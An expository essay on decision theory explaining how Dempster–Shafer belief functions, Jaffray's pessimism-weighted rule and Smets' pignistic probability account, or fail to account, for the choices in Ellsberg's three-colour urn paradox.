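# Dempster–Shafer belief functions as an account of the Ellsberg paradox

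## Ellsberg's urn and how a belief function describes it

The Ellsberg paradox is a pattern of choices between bets that no assignment of probabilities can explain. When the prize is the same, many people would rather bet on an event whose probability they know than on one whose probability they don't. Their choices seem to imply that one event is both more likely and less likely than another. Decision theorists use *risk* for situations where the chooser knows the probabilities and *ambiguity* for those where the chooser does not. The paradox is the best-known evidence that people treat the two differently.

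The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed *belief functions*, a generalisation of probability, in the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary probability puts all the weight on single possibilities, but a belief function can also put weight on a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. This is close to what a person knows in Ellsberg's examples, where some of the chances are known and the rest are not, so belief functions look like a natural way to explain the choices. It is less obvious how much they explain by themselves, since a description of what someone knows does not explain what that person will choose.

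### The urn and its four bets

Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when he published the example in 1961. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked his readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow, in a proportion nobody tells them. Someone draws one ball at random. The reader first chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV, with payoffs in dollars:

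| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, on red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II, on black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III, on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV, on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A very frequent answer, Ellsberg reported, is to prefer I to II and IV to III. Some people have the opposite preference in both pairs, and some fit neither pattern. The frequent answer rules out every probability distribution over the three colours:

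- Preferring I to II requires P(red) > P(black).
- Preferring IV to III requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

An unusual attitude to money does not explain the Ellsberg choices, because each bet pays either 100 dollars or nothing. Anyone who prefers 100 dollars to nothing and maximises expected utility will take the bet with the higher probability of winning.

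Ellsberg challenged the theory in Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, which showed how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices if those choices obey certain axioms. The axiom at stake here is the *sure-thing principle*, under which a preference between two acts must not depend on outcomes that the acts share. The size of a shared outcome seems irrelevant because both acts have the same outcome if the event that produces it happens, and the shared outcome never arrives if the event doesn't happen.

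In the urn, the shared outcome is the payoff on yellow, which is nothing for bets I and II and 100 dollars for III and IV. Without the yellow column, III is the same bet as I, and IV the same as II, so a person who prefers I to II ought to prefer III to IV. The usual chooser does not ignore yellow, because it changes how much they know about the chance of winning each bet. Adding yellow to a bet on red turns a chance of exactly 30 in 90 into one that could lie anywhere from 30 to 90 in 90. Adding it to a bet on black turns an uncertain chance into one of exactly 60 in 90.

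This was thin experimental evidence. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, notes that Ellsberg ran no experimental sessions and tried the examples mostly on faculty members at seminars, at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern, Yale and RAND. Ellsberg gave no counts. Savage had offered his axioms as norms that a reasonable person would want to obey after thinking it over, so Ellsberg wanted to know whether people who understood the axioms would take their choices back, which a quick laboratory choice would not have shown. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu did not violate the axioms, or said they wouldn't. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others kept to their choices, including Savage, in Ellsberg's words, "when last tested by me". Zappia describes the later experimental support for the pattern as overwhelming.

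Ellsberg pointed out that two existing rules for decisions under complete ignorance cannot explain the choices people make with this urn. One rule compares the worst payoffs of the two acts, and the other compares weighted averages of their worst and best payoffs. All four bets pay 0 at worst and 100 at best, so a person who followed either rule would be indifferent within each pair. The chooser is also not completely ignorant, since the description of the urn specifies that a third of the balls are red. This leaves only the distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) over the three colours, with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A representation of what the chooser knows should therefore assign 1/3 to red without dividing the remaining 2/3 between the other two colours.

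### Known chances that lead only to sets

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, was thinking about statistical inference rather than bets. His construction begins with a source whose states have ordinary probabilities. Each state narrows the truth down to a set of one or more possibilities. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains the idea with a coded message. A sender picks a code at random, with known probabilities, and under each code the message means that the answer lies in a particular set. The receiver has probabilities for the codes and knows only what these imply about the answer.

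In Ellsberg's urn, the source is the draw, described by which group the ball comes from. With probability 1/3 it is one of the thirty red balls. With probability 2/3 it is one of the other sixty, so it is black or yellow, and we know nothing more about its colour.

Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, characterize the situations that belief functions fit by this two-stage structure, with known probabilities first and complete ignorance second. Their example is a television retailer waiting for the last customer of the day. The retailer knows that 60% of customers own a cheap television, 30% a medium-priced one and 10% an expensive one, and that people replace a television with one from the same price range or the next one up. So at least 60% of customers will buy a cheap or medium-priced television, but the retailer has no idea how that 60% will divide between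 the two. The construction allows the sets of possible purchases to overlap, as they do here because owners of cheap and medium-priced televisions may both buy a medium-priced one, whereas the two groups of balls in the urn do not overlap.

The definitions follow directly. Suppose the source has states s₁, s₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and write Γ(sᵢ) for the set to which state sᵢ narrows the truth. The *mass* of a set A is the total probability of the states that lead to exactly that set:

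$$m(A)=\sum_{i:\ \Gamma(s_i)=A} p_i$$

The masses add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. The *belief* in A is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A, and the *plausibility* of A is the total mass on sets that overlap it:

$$Bel(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B), \qquad Pl(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)=1-Bel(\text{not-}A)$$

Last comes the *credal set*, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least its belief:

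$$\mathcal{P}(m)=\{P:\ P(A)\ge Bel(A)\ \text{for every } A\}$$

Denœux also describes the credal set as all the distributions that result from dividing each mass among the members of its set, in any way, and adding up what each possibility receives. Bel(A) is the smallest probability that any of these distributions gives to A, and Pl(A) is the largest.

For the urn, m(red) = 1/3 and m(black or yellow) = 2/3. Only the second mass can be divided. Giving λ of it to black and the rest to yellow produces (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), which is exactly the family of distributions that Ellsberg wrote down. The beliefs and plausibilities come out as follows:

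| Event | Bet | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | I | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | II | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | none | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | III | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | IV | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Belief and plausibility coincide for red and for black-or-yellow, the two events whose chances the chooser knows, and differ by 2/3 for the others. The table also shows why yellow causes trouble. Adding yellow to red leaves the belief at 1/3, but adding it to black raises the belief from 0 to 2/3, because the mass on black-or-yellow counts only when both colours are in the event. A probability would have to increase by the same P(yellow) both times, and the two-line proof relies on this.

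A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, would object that the 2/3 can be divided between black and yellow, for instance equally, since nothing favours either colour. Jaffray and Wakker locate the disagreement here. Both sides accept the probabilities of the source, but the Bayesian also assigns probabilities inside each set, even if this takes a subjective judgement, while the user of belief functions stops at what the information supports. Ellsberg doubted that anyone is so completely ignorant about the sixty balls, since a subject can always wonder whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, and in which direction. The mass function therefore represents the urn's description accurately but may leave out some of what a suspicious subject believes.

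### Two readings of belief

What does it mean that Bel(black) = 0? Nobody in the experiment is certain that the ball won't be black.

Belief can be read as a lower bound on an unknown probability. The urn has a definite composition, so black has a definite chance somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and Bel(black) is the lower end of that range. Belief can also be read as the probability that the evidence proves the event. The ball drawn is either one of the thirty, which proves that it is red, or one of the sixty, which proves only that it is black or yellow. Neither result proves black, so the probability that the evidence proves black is zero. On this second reading, plausibility is the probability that the evidence leaves the event possible.

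The readings give identical numbers for the urn as it stands, but the theory's founders did not think the choice between them was settled. Forty years after the first papers, Dempster and Shafer wrote in their foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007) that they still met "confusion and disagreement about how to interpret the theory".

One difference between the readings is which states of knowledge they allow. Suppose a person knows only that no colour makes up more than half of the balls in another three-colour urn. Any single colour might be missing, so each has a lower bound of 0. Any two colours together must make up at least half, so each pair has a lower bound of 1/2. To get these bounds from a mass function, each of the three pairs would need a mass of 1/2, for a total of 3/2, and the set of all three colours would need a mass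 of −1/2 to bring the total back to 1. No source with known chances can produce a negative probability, so a set of distributions can describe what the person knows about this urn, but a belief function can't.

Dempster used the same numbers in the 1967 paper, which Yager and Liu reprint, within a hierarchy of approaches that Savage had suggested to him. He granted that a reader who cares about bets and rational decisions might see no good reason to leave such cases out. He left them out because a source with known chances allows a particular method of combining independent pieces of evidence and conditioning on new information, and he considered that method the crux of the paper. The lower-bound reading suggests a different method of conditioning, so the choice of reading starts to matter once the chooser learns something about the ball.

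### A ranking of beliefs is not a theory of choice

Ranking the bets by belief alone gives the order that Ellsberg's subjects prefer. Red has a belief of 1/3 and black has 0, while black-or-yellow has 2/3 and red-or-yellow has 1/3. This match does not by itself solve the paradox.

The plausibilities come from the same masses but rank the bets the other way round. Black is more plausible than red (2/3 against 1/3), and red-or-yellow is more plausible than black-or-yellow (1 against 2/3). This matches the less common pattern of choosing II and III. The same belief function therefore fits both cautious and adventurous choosers, who differ in whether they act on the beliefs or the plausibilities. Settling which bets are preferred requires an additional rule, such as the economist Jean-Yves Jaffray's, which weighs the worst and best outcomes in each set, or Philippe Smets's, which turns beliefs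 into probabilities for betting.

The founding works on belief functions offer little help with decisions. Dempster's subject was inference from samples. Shafer's 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, turned Dempster's construction into a general theory of evidence but, as Denœux notes, did not address decision-making. In a 1982 paper that remained unpublished until 2016, Shafer proposed a *constructive decision theory* that did not use utilities.

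Shafer objected that utilities are rarely as self-contained as decision theorists assume. To assign a utility to owning a new car, a person must already have guessed the chances of losing their licence or falling too ill to drive, and describing the situation in more detail might change the number. He replaced utilities with goals, which are ways for things to turn out that the person decides to value regardless of what else happens. In the version Denœux presents, the person gives each goal a weight, and an act scores the total weight of the goals it achieves minus the total weight of those it rules out. When the effects of an act are uncertain, this amounts to ranking acts by the weighted sum of Bel + Pl over the goals. If the belief function is an ordinary probability, the ranking agrees with expected utility.

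When the score is applied to the urn, with winning the 100 dollars as the only goal, it does not reproduce Ellsberg's choices. Bets I and II tie, with 1/3 + 1/3 for bet I and 0 + 2/3 for bet II. Bets III and IV also tie, with 1/3 + 1 for bet III and 2/3 + 2/3 for bet IV. Black has less belief than red but more plausibility, and the two differences cancel because the score weights belief and plausibility equally. A chooser who counted only belief in winning would compare 1/3 with 0 and 2/3 with 1/3, and would pick bets I and IV, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did.

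## Jaffray's rule: weighing the worst and best outcomes

Counting only belief in winning is enough to rank bets with a single prize, but many choices have more than two possible outcomes, and people differ in how cautious they are. Jaffray (1989), in *Linear Utility Theory for Belief Functions*, addressed both points by extending expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived from axioms about lotteries with known chances. Jaffray applied the same axioms to belief functions and derived a rule that accounts separately for a person's attitudes to risk and to ambiguity.

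### From colours to payoffs

The rule evaluates sets of outcomes, so the mass first has to move from the colours to the payoffs. Take a set of states A and collect every outcome that the act f could produce if the truth lies in A. This set of outcomes, f(A), receives the mass of A. If several sets of states lead to the same set of outcomes, their masses add up:

$$m_f(B)=\sum_{A:\ f(A)=B} m(A)$$

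In Ellsberg's urn only two masses have to move:

| Bet | The 1/3 on red goes to | The 2/3 on black-or-yellow goes to |
|---|---|---|
| I, on red | {100} | {0} |
| II, on black | {0} | {0, 100} |
| III, on red or yellow | {100} | {0, 100} |
| IV, on black or yellow | {0} | {100} |

Bets I and IV have become ordinary lotteries, with all the mass on single payoffs. Bets II and III keep a mass of 2/3 on the pair {0, 100}, and expected utility has no value for a pair. Jaffray's rule values each set by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, and then averages over the sets by mass:

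$$V(f)=\sum_{B} m_f(B)\,\big[\alpha\,u(\text{worst in }B)+(1-\alpha)\,u(\text{best in }B)\big]$$

The *pessimism index* α ranges from 0 to 1. It may vary with the worst and best outcomes, so a person can be more cautious about a range of 0 to 1,000 dollars than about a range of 0 to 10 dollars. When α is 1, the value is the *lower expected utility*, the average of the worst cases. When every set contains a single outcome, α has no effect and the rule is the same as expected utility.

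If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the four bets have these values:

| Bet | Value | Value if α = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | (1 − α)2/3 | 1/6 |
| III | 1/3 + (1 − α)2/3 | 1/2 |
| IV | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Bet I beats bet II when 1/3 > (1 − α)2/3, and bet IV beats bet III when 2/3 > 1/3 + (1 − α)2/3. Both inequalities reduce to α > 1/2, so anyone pessimistic enough to have α above 1/2 makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Anyone with α below 1/2 makes the opposite choices, and anyone with α exactly 1/2 is indifferent between the bets in each pair.

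Savage's theory allows a person who suspects that few of the balls are black to choose I and III, but no value of α in Jaffray's rule produces that pair of choices from this mass function. We would have to change the masses to describe such a person.

An explanation that depends on the right α would be circular if the urn choices were the only way to measure α, but Denœux describes a separate test. We offer the chooser an outcome somewhere between a worst and a best, with no further information, and look for a lottery on those two outcomes that they like equally well. The probability of the worst outcome in that lottery is α. For example, someone who likes a bet on a wholly unknown event as much as a 25% chance at the same prize has an α of 3/4, and the rule then predicts both Ellsberg choices.

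The computer scientist Thomas Strat used a constant α and interpreted it as the chooser's own probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. Srivastava (1997), in *Decision making under ambiguity*, retells his example of a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors and a 6-dollar fee to spin. Four sectors pay 1 dollar, two pay 5, two pay 10, one pays 20, and a cover hides the label on the last, which could be any of the four amounts. The expected payoff is 5.50 dollars if the hidden label is the worst one and 7.40 if it is the best, which gives 7.40 − 1.90α. A player who cares only about the average payoff should spin if α is below about 0.74. Since the carnival operator chose the labels, Srivastava would assume the hidden label is the worst one and decline to spin.

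This interpretation suits the wheel better than the urn. With α = 3/4, a person holding bet II acts as if black had a probability of 1/6. The same person holding bet III acts as if yellow had a probability of 1/6, which leaves 1/2 for black. But someone filled the urn before the choice, and a mixture that is bad for bet II is good for bet III. So α makes little sense as a belief about the urn and works better as an attitude to not knowing, which is how Jaffray meant it.

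### What each axiom contributes

In Denœux's presentation, Jaffray's rule rests on four axioms. *Ordering* requires that the chooser can compare any two prospects and that the comparisons are transitive. *Continuity* rules out prospects so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else. *Independence* requires that mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred. For example, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C to a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C.

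These three axioms, which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's with belief functions in place of probabilities, yield a linear rule. Each set of outcomes has a value, and the value of an act is the average of these values, weighted by mass. But the axioms so far allow the sets to have almost any values, so with ten outcomes a chooser would have to assign values to 1,023 sets.

*Dominance* requires that a set A be at least as good as a set B whenever A's worst outcome is at least as good as B's worst and A's best is at least as good as B's best. Two sets with the same worst and best outcomes must therefore have the same value, whatever other outcomes they contain. With ten outcomes, this leaves only 55 values to specify, one for each possible pair of worst and best.

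Gul and Pesendorfer (2008), who credit Jaffray with the rule, give a short argument in *Measurable Ambiguity* for ignoring intermediate outcomes. Suppose an act pays $0, $50 or $100 in three states about which the chooser knows nothing. Raising the $50 to $100 can't make the act worse, and lowering it to $0 can't make it better. Either change produces an act that pays $0 or $100, and the chooser knows nothing about which it will pay, so the two altered acts are equally good. The original is no better than the first and no worse than the second, so it must be equally good too.

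Grant, Roorda and Yang (2025), in *Expected balanced uncertain utility*, reject the conclusion that only the worst and best outcomes matter. It forces everyone to rank the set {0.01, 10.01} above {0, 8, 9, 10}, because both extremes are a cent higher. They see no reason to make this ranking a principle when it could be a matter of taste. They prove that, in their theory, a chooser who always prefers an act that pays more in every state has to ignore the middle outcomes. So they don't require that preference, arguing that a chooser who perceives only sets of outcomes may be unable to tell that one act pays more in every state. Giving it up is harder to justify when the chooser can see the payoff table, as Ellsberg's subjects could. The dispute doesn't affect the account of Ellsberg's urn, because each bet there has only two payoffs and so no middle outcomes.

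### The sure-thing principle for unambiguous events

Jaffray's axioms are about belief functions over outcomes, which people don't choose directly. Jaffray and Wakker started instead from acts, as Savage had, and asked how much of the sure-thing principle still holds.

Under the *neutrality axiom*, two acts are equally good if they generate the same belief function over outcomes. The axiom combines two ideas. First, if the chooser knows only that the truth lies in the set given by the source, only the range of possible outcomes matters. Second, the states of the source matter only through their probabilities, as in any lottery.

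They then call an event *unambiguous* if every state of the source determines whether it happens. In Ellsberg's urn, red is unambiguous, and so is black-or-yellow. Red-or-black is ambiguous, because learning that the ball is one of the sixty black or yellow balls does not determine whether it is black. The *weak sure-thing principle* limits Savage's axiom to pairs of acts that differ only on an unambiguous event.

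Their theorem states that, given neutrality and an ordering of the acts, continuity and the weak sure-thing principle both hold exactly when the linear rule represents the preferences. Reducing that rule to worst and best outcomes also requires the dominance axiom. A coin toss illustrates the main step of the proof. Heads leads to one of the two prospects being compared, and tails leads to a third prospect that is the same in either case. Because heads is an unambiguous event, the weak sure-thing principle makes the third prospect irrelevant to the comparison, which is the independence axiom.

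Ellsberg's choices are now permissible, because bets I and II differ on red-or-black, which is ambiguous, and so the weak principle does not apply to them. It does apply to some other bets on the same urn. Suppose a person prefers 40 dollars on either black or yellow to 100 dollars on black alone, with nothing on red in both cases. If both acts instead paid 100 dollars on red, the person would have to keep that preference, because the acts differ only on black-or-yellow, which is unambiguous. Jaffray's rule preserves the preference, since the change adds 1/3 to the value of each act.

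Jaffray and Wakker's argument for leaving ambiguous events out of the sure-thing principle doesn't rely on what people happen to choose. Their abstract states can be replaced with colours, using an urn that holds black, yellow and green balls in completely unknown proportions. All we know about a bet on black is that it may win or lose. The same is true of a bet on black-or-yellow, so by neutrality the two are equally good. Now suppose both bets also pay on green. The first may still lose, but the second is certain to win. It seems natural to prefer the certain win, but the full sure-thing principle forbids this because the bets still differ only in their payoff on yellow. The shared payoff on green matters because it makes only one of the bets certain, just as adding yellow to the bet on black in Ellsberg's urn gives that bet a known chance of winning.

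The evidence on whether people follow the weak principle is mixed. Jaffray and Wakker cite experiments that Michèle Cohen and Jaffray published in 1988, which suggest that people respect the sure-thing principle when the event is unambiguous. Cohen and Jaffray had used that hypothesis to explain the Ellsberg paradox. But the economist Maurice Allais had found contrary evidence. In his problems all the chances are known, so every event is unambiguous, yet many people's choices still depend on an outcome that the options share. The weak principle is therefore consistent with the choices of Ellsberg's subjects but still conflicts with those of Allais's. Grant and colleagues designed their theory partly to allow for Allais's findings.

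The theorem also assumes that we already know which events are unambiguous. Gul and Pesendorfer infer this from behaviour, counting an event as unambiguous if the chooser obeys the sure-thing principle for it and its complement. In *Expected Uncertain Utility Theory* (2014), they model acts as leading to intervals of prizes and apply this approach to Ellsberg's paradox.

### A bet that wins more often but ranks no higher

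Jaffray and Wakker acknowledge an awkward feature of the three-colour example. The bet on black-or-yellow wins whenever the bet on black does, and sometimes when it doesn't, yet the two rank equal whatever the value of α.

They consider the tie between the dominated bet and the better one a consequence of complete objectivity, and they do not think it irrational, since the dominated bet never beats the better one. They add that Bayesians also accept such ties when one act is better than another only on an event of probability zero. They also mention a way to avoid the tie, which Cohen and Jaffray explored in 1980, by preferring the better bet and giving up the transitivity of indifference.

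The comparison with probability zero is unconvincing, because a Bayesian who gives yellow a probability of zero ignores it in every bet. Jaffray's chooser will pay nothing to add yellow to a bet on black but will pay to add it to a bet on black-or-green, and may still think yellow is quite likely to come up.

The problem also affects strict preferences. Suppose the bet on black pays 100.01 dollars and the bet on black-or-yellow pays 100. With a constant α below 1, the rule strictly prefers the bet on black, giving up a 100-dollar prize on yellow for one more cent on black.

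The appeal to objectivity is better, though it doesn't support the full conclusion. If the chooser knows nothing about the colours, favouring a bet because it covers two colours instead of one would be arbitrary, since another description might count those two as a single colour. That is a good reason to rank a bet on green equal to both a bet on black and a bet on black-or-yellow. Transitivity then makes black equal to black-or-yellow, even though the second contains the first under any description. Jaffray and Wakker keep transitivity and so accept this equality.

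### Other theories that make the same predictions

When α is 1, Jaffray's rule coincides with two well-known theories of ambiguity that do not need belief functions.

Maximin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised, judges each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. If that set is the credal set of a mass function, the result is the lower expected utility. Moving every mass to the act's worst state in the set of states it is assigned to produces a distribution in the credal set, and no other distribution there gives the act a lower expected utility.

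The other is *Choquet expected utility*, in which Schmeidler replaced probabilities with weights that need not be additive. The chooser starts with the lowest utility and adds each step up to the next level, multiplied by the weight on reaching at least that level. If belief supplies the weights, a set of outcomes whose worst member has utility w counts towards every step up to w and none above it, so it contributes its mass times w. These contributions add up to the lower expected utility again. Any other constant α also yields a Choquet rule, with α·Bel + (1 − α)·Pl as the weights.

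Ellsberg's choices therefore do not support belief functions specifically, and they require little ambiguity. A maximin chooser prefers I to II if the lowest chance of black in their set is below 1/3, and IV to III if the highest chance is above 1/3. A range from 0.30 to 0.37 would be enough, far narrower than the 0 to 2/3 that the urn's description allows.

Choices with three or more outcomes reveal more than Ellsberg's bets, which have only two. As Dillenberger and Segal (2015) explain, with three outcomes a person might mind ambiguity between the best and the middle outcome less than ambiguity between the middle and the worst. Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, argued that Choquet expected utility may face the same kind of difficulty that Ellsberg raised for Savage, because it keeps some of the separability between events that expected utility has. Baillon,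 L'Haridon and Placido (2011), in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes*, showed that Machina's examples also count against maximin, the version of maximin that puts a weight α on the worst case, and two other popular models.

A choice of this kind shows what is at stake for Jaffray's rule. An urn has 50 balls marked 1 or 2 and 50 marked 3 or 4, and nobody knows the split within either fifty. The bets pay in dollars:

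| Bet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Bet X puts a mass of 1/2 on {50, 100} and 1/2 on {0, 50}. Bet Y puts 1/2 on a certain 50 and 1/2 on {0, 100}. A person could reasonably prefer either bet, since X has a little ambiguity in both halves of the mass and Y has a lot in one half. But with a constant α, the rule implies indifference, because both bets have the value ½[u(50) + (1 − α)].

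If α can vary with the outcomes, as Jaffray allowed, the tie disappears. Let 50 dollars have a utility of 1/2, and let α be 0.7 for the range from 0 to 100 and 0.6 for the two narrower ranges. Bet X is then worth 0.45 and bet Y 0.40. Examples like this count against a constant α but not against Jaffray's general rule, though the general rule requires estimating more numbers. Denœux reports a related proposal by Ma and colleagues, who avoid both Ellsberg's and Machina's paradoxes by computing α from the amount of ambiguity in the prospect. He finds the proposal otherwise weakly justified.

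How much Machina's examples prove is disputed. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* suggests that a strict preference in his three-outcome problem might instead arise because people do not treat a lottery and the sum of money they consider equal to it as interchangeable prizes.

### Einhorn and Hogarth's data

Srivastava tested a version of Strat's approach on experiments that the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published in 1986. Their subjects chose between an urn with known contents and an ambiguous one. In two of the problems, the known urn had 50 red and 50 black balls, and the ambiguous urn had 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a ball of a specified colour won or lost the subject 100 dollars. In the other two problems, drawing a ball numbered 687 won or lost the subject 1,000 dollars. The known urn had one such ball among 1,000, while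 anywhere from none to all of the balls in the ambiguous urn could be numbered 687.

| Problem | Known urn | Ambiguous urn | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 100 dollars, known chance 0.5 | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| Lose 100 dollars, known chance 0.5 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Win 1,000 dollars, known chance 0.001 | 43% | 35% | 22% (the remainder) |
| Lose 1,000 dollars, known chance 0.001 | 75% | 5% | 20% |

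Under Srivastava's rule, a person compares the worst cases first, which amounts to setting α to 1, and looks at the best cases only to break a tie. The rule predicts that everyone will choose the known urn in all four problems. More subjects chose the known urn than the ambiguous one each time, and Srivastava considers the rule validated. But a majority chose the known urn only in the last problem, and when subjects stood to lose 100 dollars, most were indifferent.

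Srivastava needs an extra assumption to explain the long-shot gain, where the ambiguous urn's share rose from 19% to 35%. In the worst case, the known urn is better by only one chance in a thousand. The assumption is that some people cannot notice so small a difference, so they treat the worst cases as tied and compare the best cases, which favour the ambiguous urn. Srivastava suggests 1% of the utility at stake as a possible threshold, but says that nobody has measured it and that it probably varies with wealth and attitude to risk. If the threshold is chosen after seeing the shift, the fact that it accounts for the shift is not evidence for the rule.

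Jaffray's rule does better here if α varies between people. Let p be the known chance. For gains, a person prefers the known urn if α is above 1 − p, and for losses if α is above p. At even chances both cut-offs are 0.5, but for the long shots the cut-off is 0.999 for gains and 0.001 for losses. A moderately pessimistic person should therefore switch to the ambiguous urn for the long-shot gain, and almost everyone should choose the known urn for the long-shot loss. Both shifts appear in the data, and the rule explains them without assuming a threshold of perception.

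The sizes fit less well. The 43% who chose the known urn for the long-shot gain would all need an index above 0.999. The people who were indifferent at even chances would need an index of exactly 0.5, a strange coincidence for a third of the subjects in one problem and more than half in another. Since the cut-off at even chances is the same for gains and losses, the fall from 47% to 30% requires people to be less pessimistic about losing 100 dollars than about winning it. The general rule permits this because α may depend on the outcomes, but the axioms don't predict it.

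## Smets' rule: turning beliefs into betting probabilities

An index of exactly 0.5 would be less of a coincidence if people split an unknown chance equally among the possibilities. Philippe Smets built an equal split into the *transferable belief model*, which Smets and Kennes (1994) describe as having two levels. At the credal level, a person holds beliefs as a belief function. At the pignistic level (from the Latin *pignus*, a wager), the person converts the belief function into a probability to make a choice, and then maximises expected utility.

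Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, gives the example of a murder witness who reports that the killer was a man. We consider the witness 70% reliable, and before the testimony we had no more reason to suspect a man than a woman. A Bayesian adds half of the remaining 0.3 to the 0.7 and gets a probability of 0.85. Smets assigns a belief of only 0.7, because if the witness is unreliable, the testimony reveals nothing about the killer's sex. If we had to bet, Smets' rule would also divide the 0.3 equally and give 0.85. But in his model the 0.85 is used only to make decisions, and the belief remains 0.7.

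### The formula and the reasons for it

The *pignistic probability* of a possibility x is the sum of its equal shares of every mass that covers it, where |A| is the number of possibilities in the set A:

$$BetP(x)=\sum_{A:\ x\in A}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

In Ellsberg's urn, Smets' rule leaves red with 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 equally between black and yellow, so each colour has a probability of 1/3. Bets I and II therefore each win with probability 1/3, and bets III and IV each win with probability 2/3. The rule predicts indifference between I and II and between III and IV.

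One of Smets' two reasons for using a probability is that it keeps decisions coherent. Without one, a person may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone used their beliefs about the urn as prices for tickets that pay 100 dollars. They would pay 66 dollars for a ticket on black-or-yellow, and they would sell a ticket on black and a ticket on yellow for a dollar each, because their belief in each colour is 0. If the ticket they bought wins, one of the tickets they sold also wins, and they must pay out the 100 dollars they won. They therefore lose 64 dollars whichever ball is drawn.

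This argument assumes that a person will buy or sell a ticket at the same price. A more cautious trader could buy at the belief and sell only at the plausibility, asking 67 dollars each for the tickets on black and yellow. Such a trader avoids the sure loss without dividing the 2/3 between the two colors.

Smets' other reason is *linearity*. Two friends toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You have beliefs about whether each friend would want cola, wine or beer, and you can buy only one drink. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend and average them, or average the two belief functions and then work out betting probabilities. Smets requires both methods to give the same answer.

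Equal division follows if the rule is linear, relabelling the possibilities makes no difference, and impossible events get probability zero. Every belief function is a mass-weighted average of belief functions that each put all their mass on one set, so by linearity we need a rule only for those. Possibilities outside the set are impossible and get probability zero, while those inside it get equal shares because swapping them leaves the belief function unchanged.

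Smets (2005) argued that linearity is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, find his derivation technical and not very compelling. Linearity alone does not rule out the Ellsberg choices, since Jaffray's rule is also linear and allows them. Jaffray lets the value of an unknown set depend on the chooser's pessimism, whereas Smets requires a probability over the set's members.

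### Why no single probability will do

Dividing the 2/3 unequally would not produce both of Ellsberg's choices either. No rule that converts the masses into one probability distribution for all four bets can, because the two choices require red to be both more likely and less likely than black. For example, the *plausibility transform* rescales the plausibilities of the single colours to add up to 1. It gives red 1/5 and the other colours 2/5 each, which leads to choosing IV over III but also II over I.

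At the credal level, the transferable belief model distinguishes red, with a belief of 1/3, from black, with a belief of 0, but this distinction disappears when the person has to bet. Denœux and Shenoy describe Smets' rule as "unable to explain Ellsberg's paradox" because it has no parameter for a person's attitude to ambiguity. Smets' 2000 overview of the model does not mention Ellsberg.

Smets's *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, posted online in 2013, addresses a case closer to Ellsberg's urn, in which people know only that the true probabilities lie in some set. Its betting probability equals the one a Bayesian would get by treating all distributions in the set as equally likely and averaging them. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and averages 1/3, the same as the known chance of red, so the bets tie again.

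### How the list of possibilities matters

Equal division depends on how finely we list the possibilities. Suppose some yellow balls may be striped and others plain, in unknown numbers. The mass of 2/3 now covers three possibilities, so black gets 2/9 and the two kinds of yellow get 4/9 between them:

| List of possibilities | Black | Yellow | I or II? | III or IV? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 1/3 | 1/3 | Tie | Tie |
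| Yellow split in two | 2/9 | 4/9 | I | III |
| Black split in two | 4/9 | 2/9 | II | IV |

To get both Ellsberg choices, we would have to give yellow more than half of the mass on {black, yellow} when comparing I with II and give black more than half when comparing III with IV, but nothing in the bets justifies changing the split.

Smets called this list the *betting frame* and also had a rule for choosing it. Two possibilities count as one if every bet on offer must pay the same on both. The stripes don't affect any payoff, so they add no possibilities to the list. In the choice between I and II, bet I separates red from the other colours and bet II separates black, so the list is red, black and yellow. Bets III and IV make the same separations, so the list is the same and the two bets in each pair tie.

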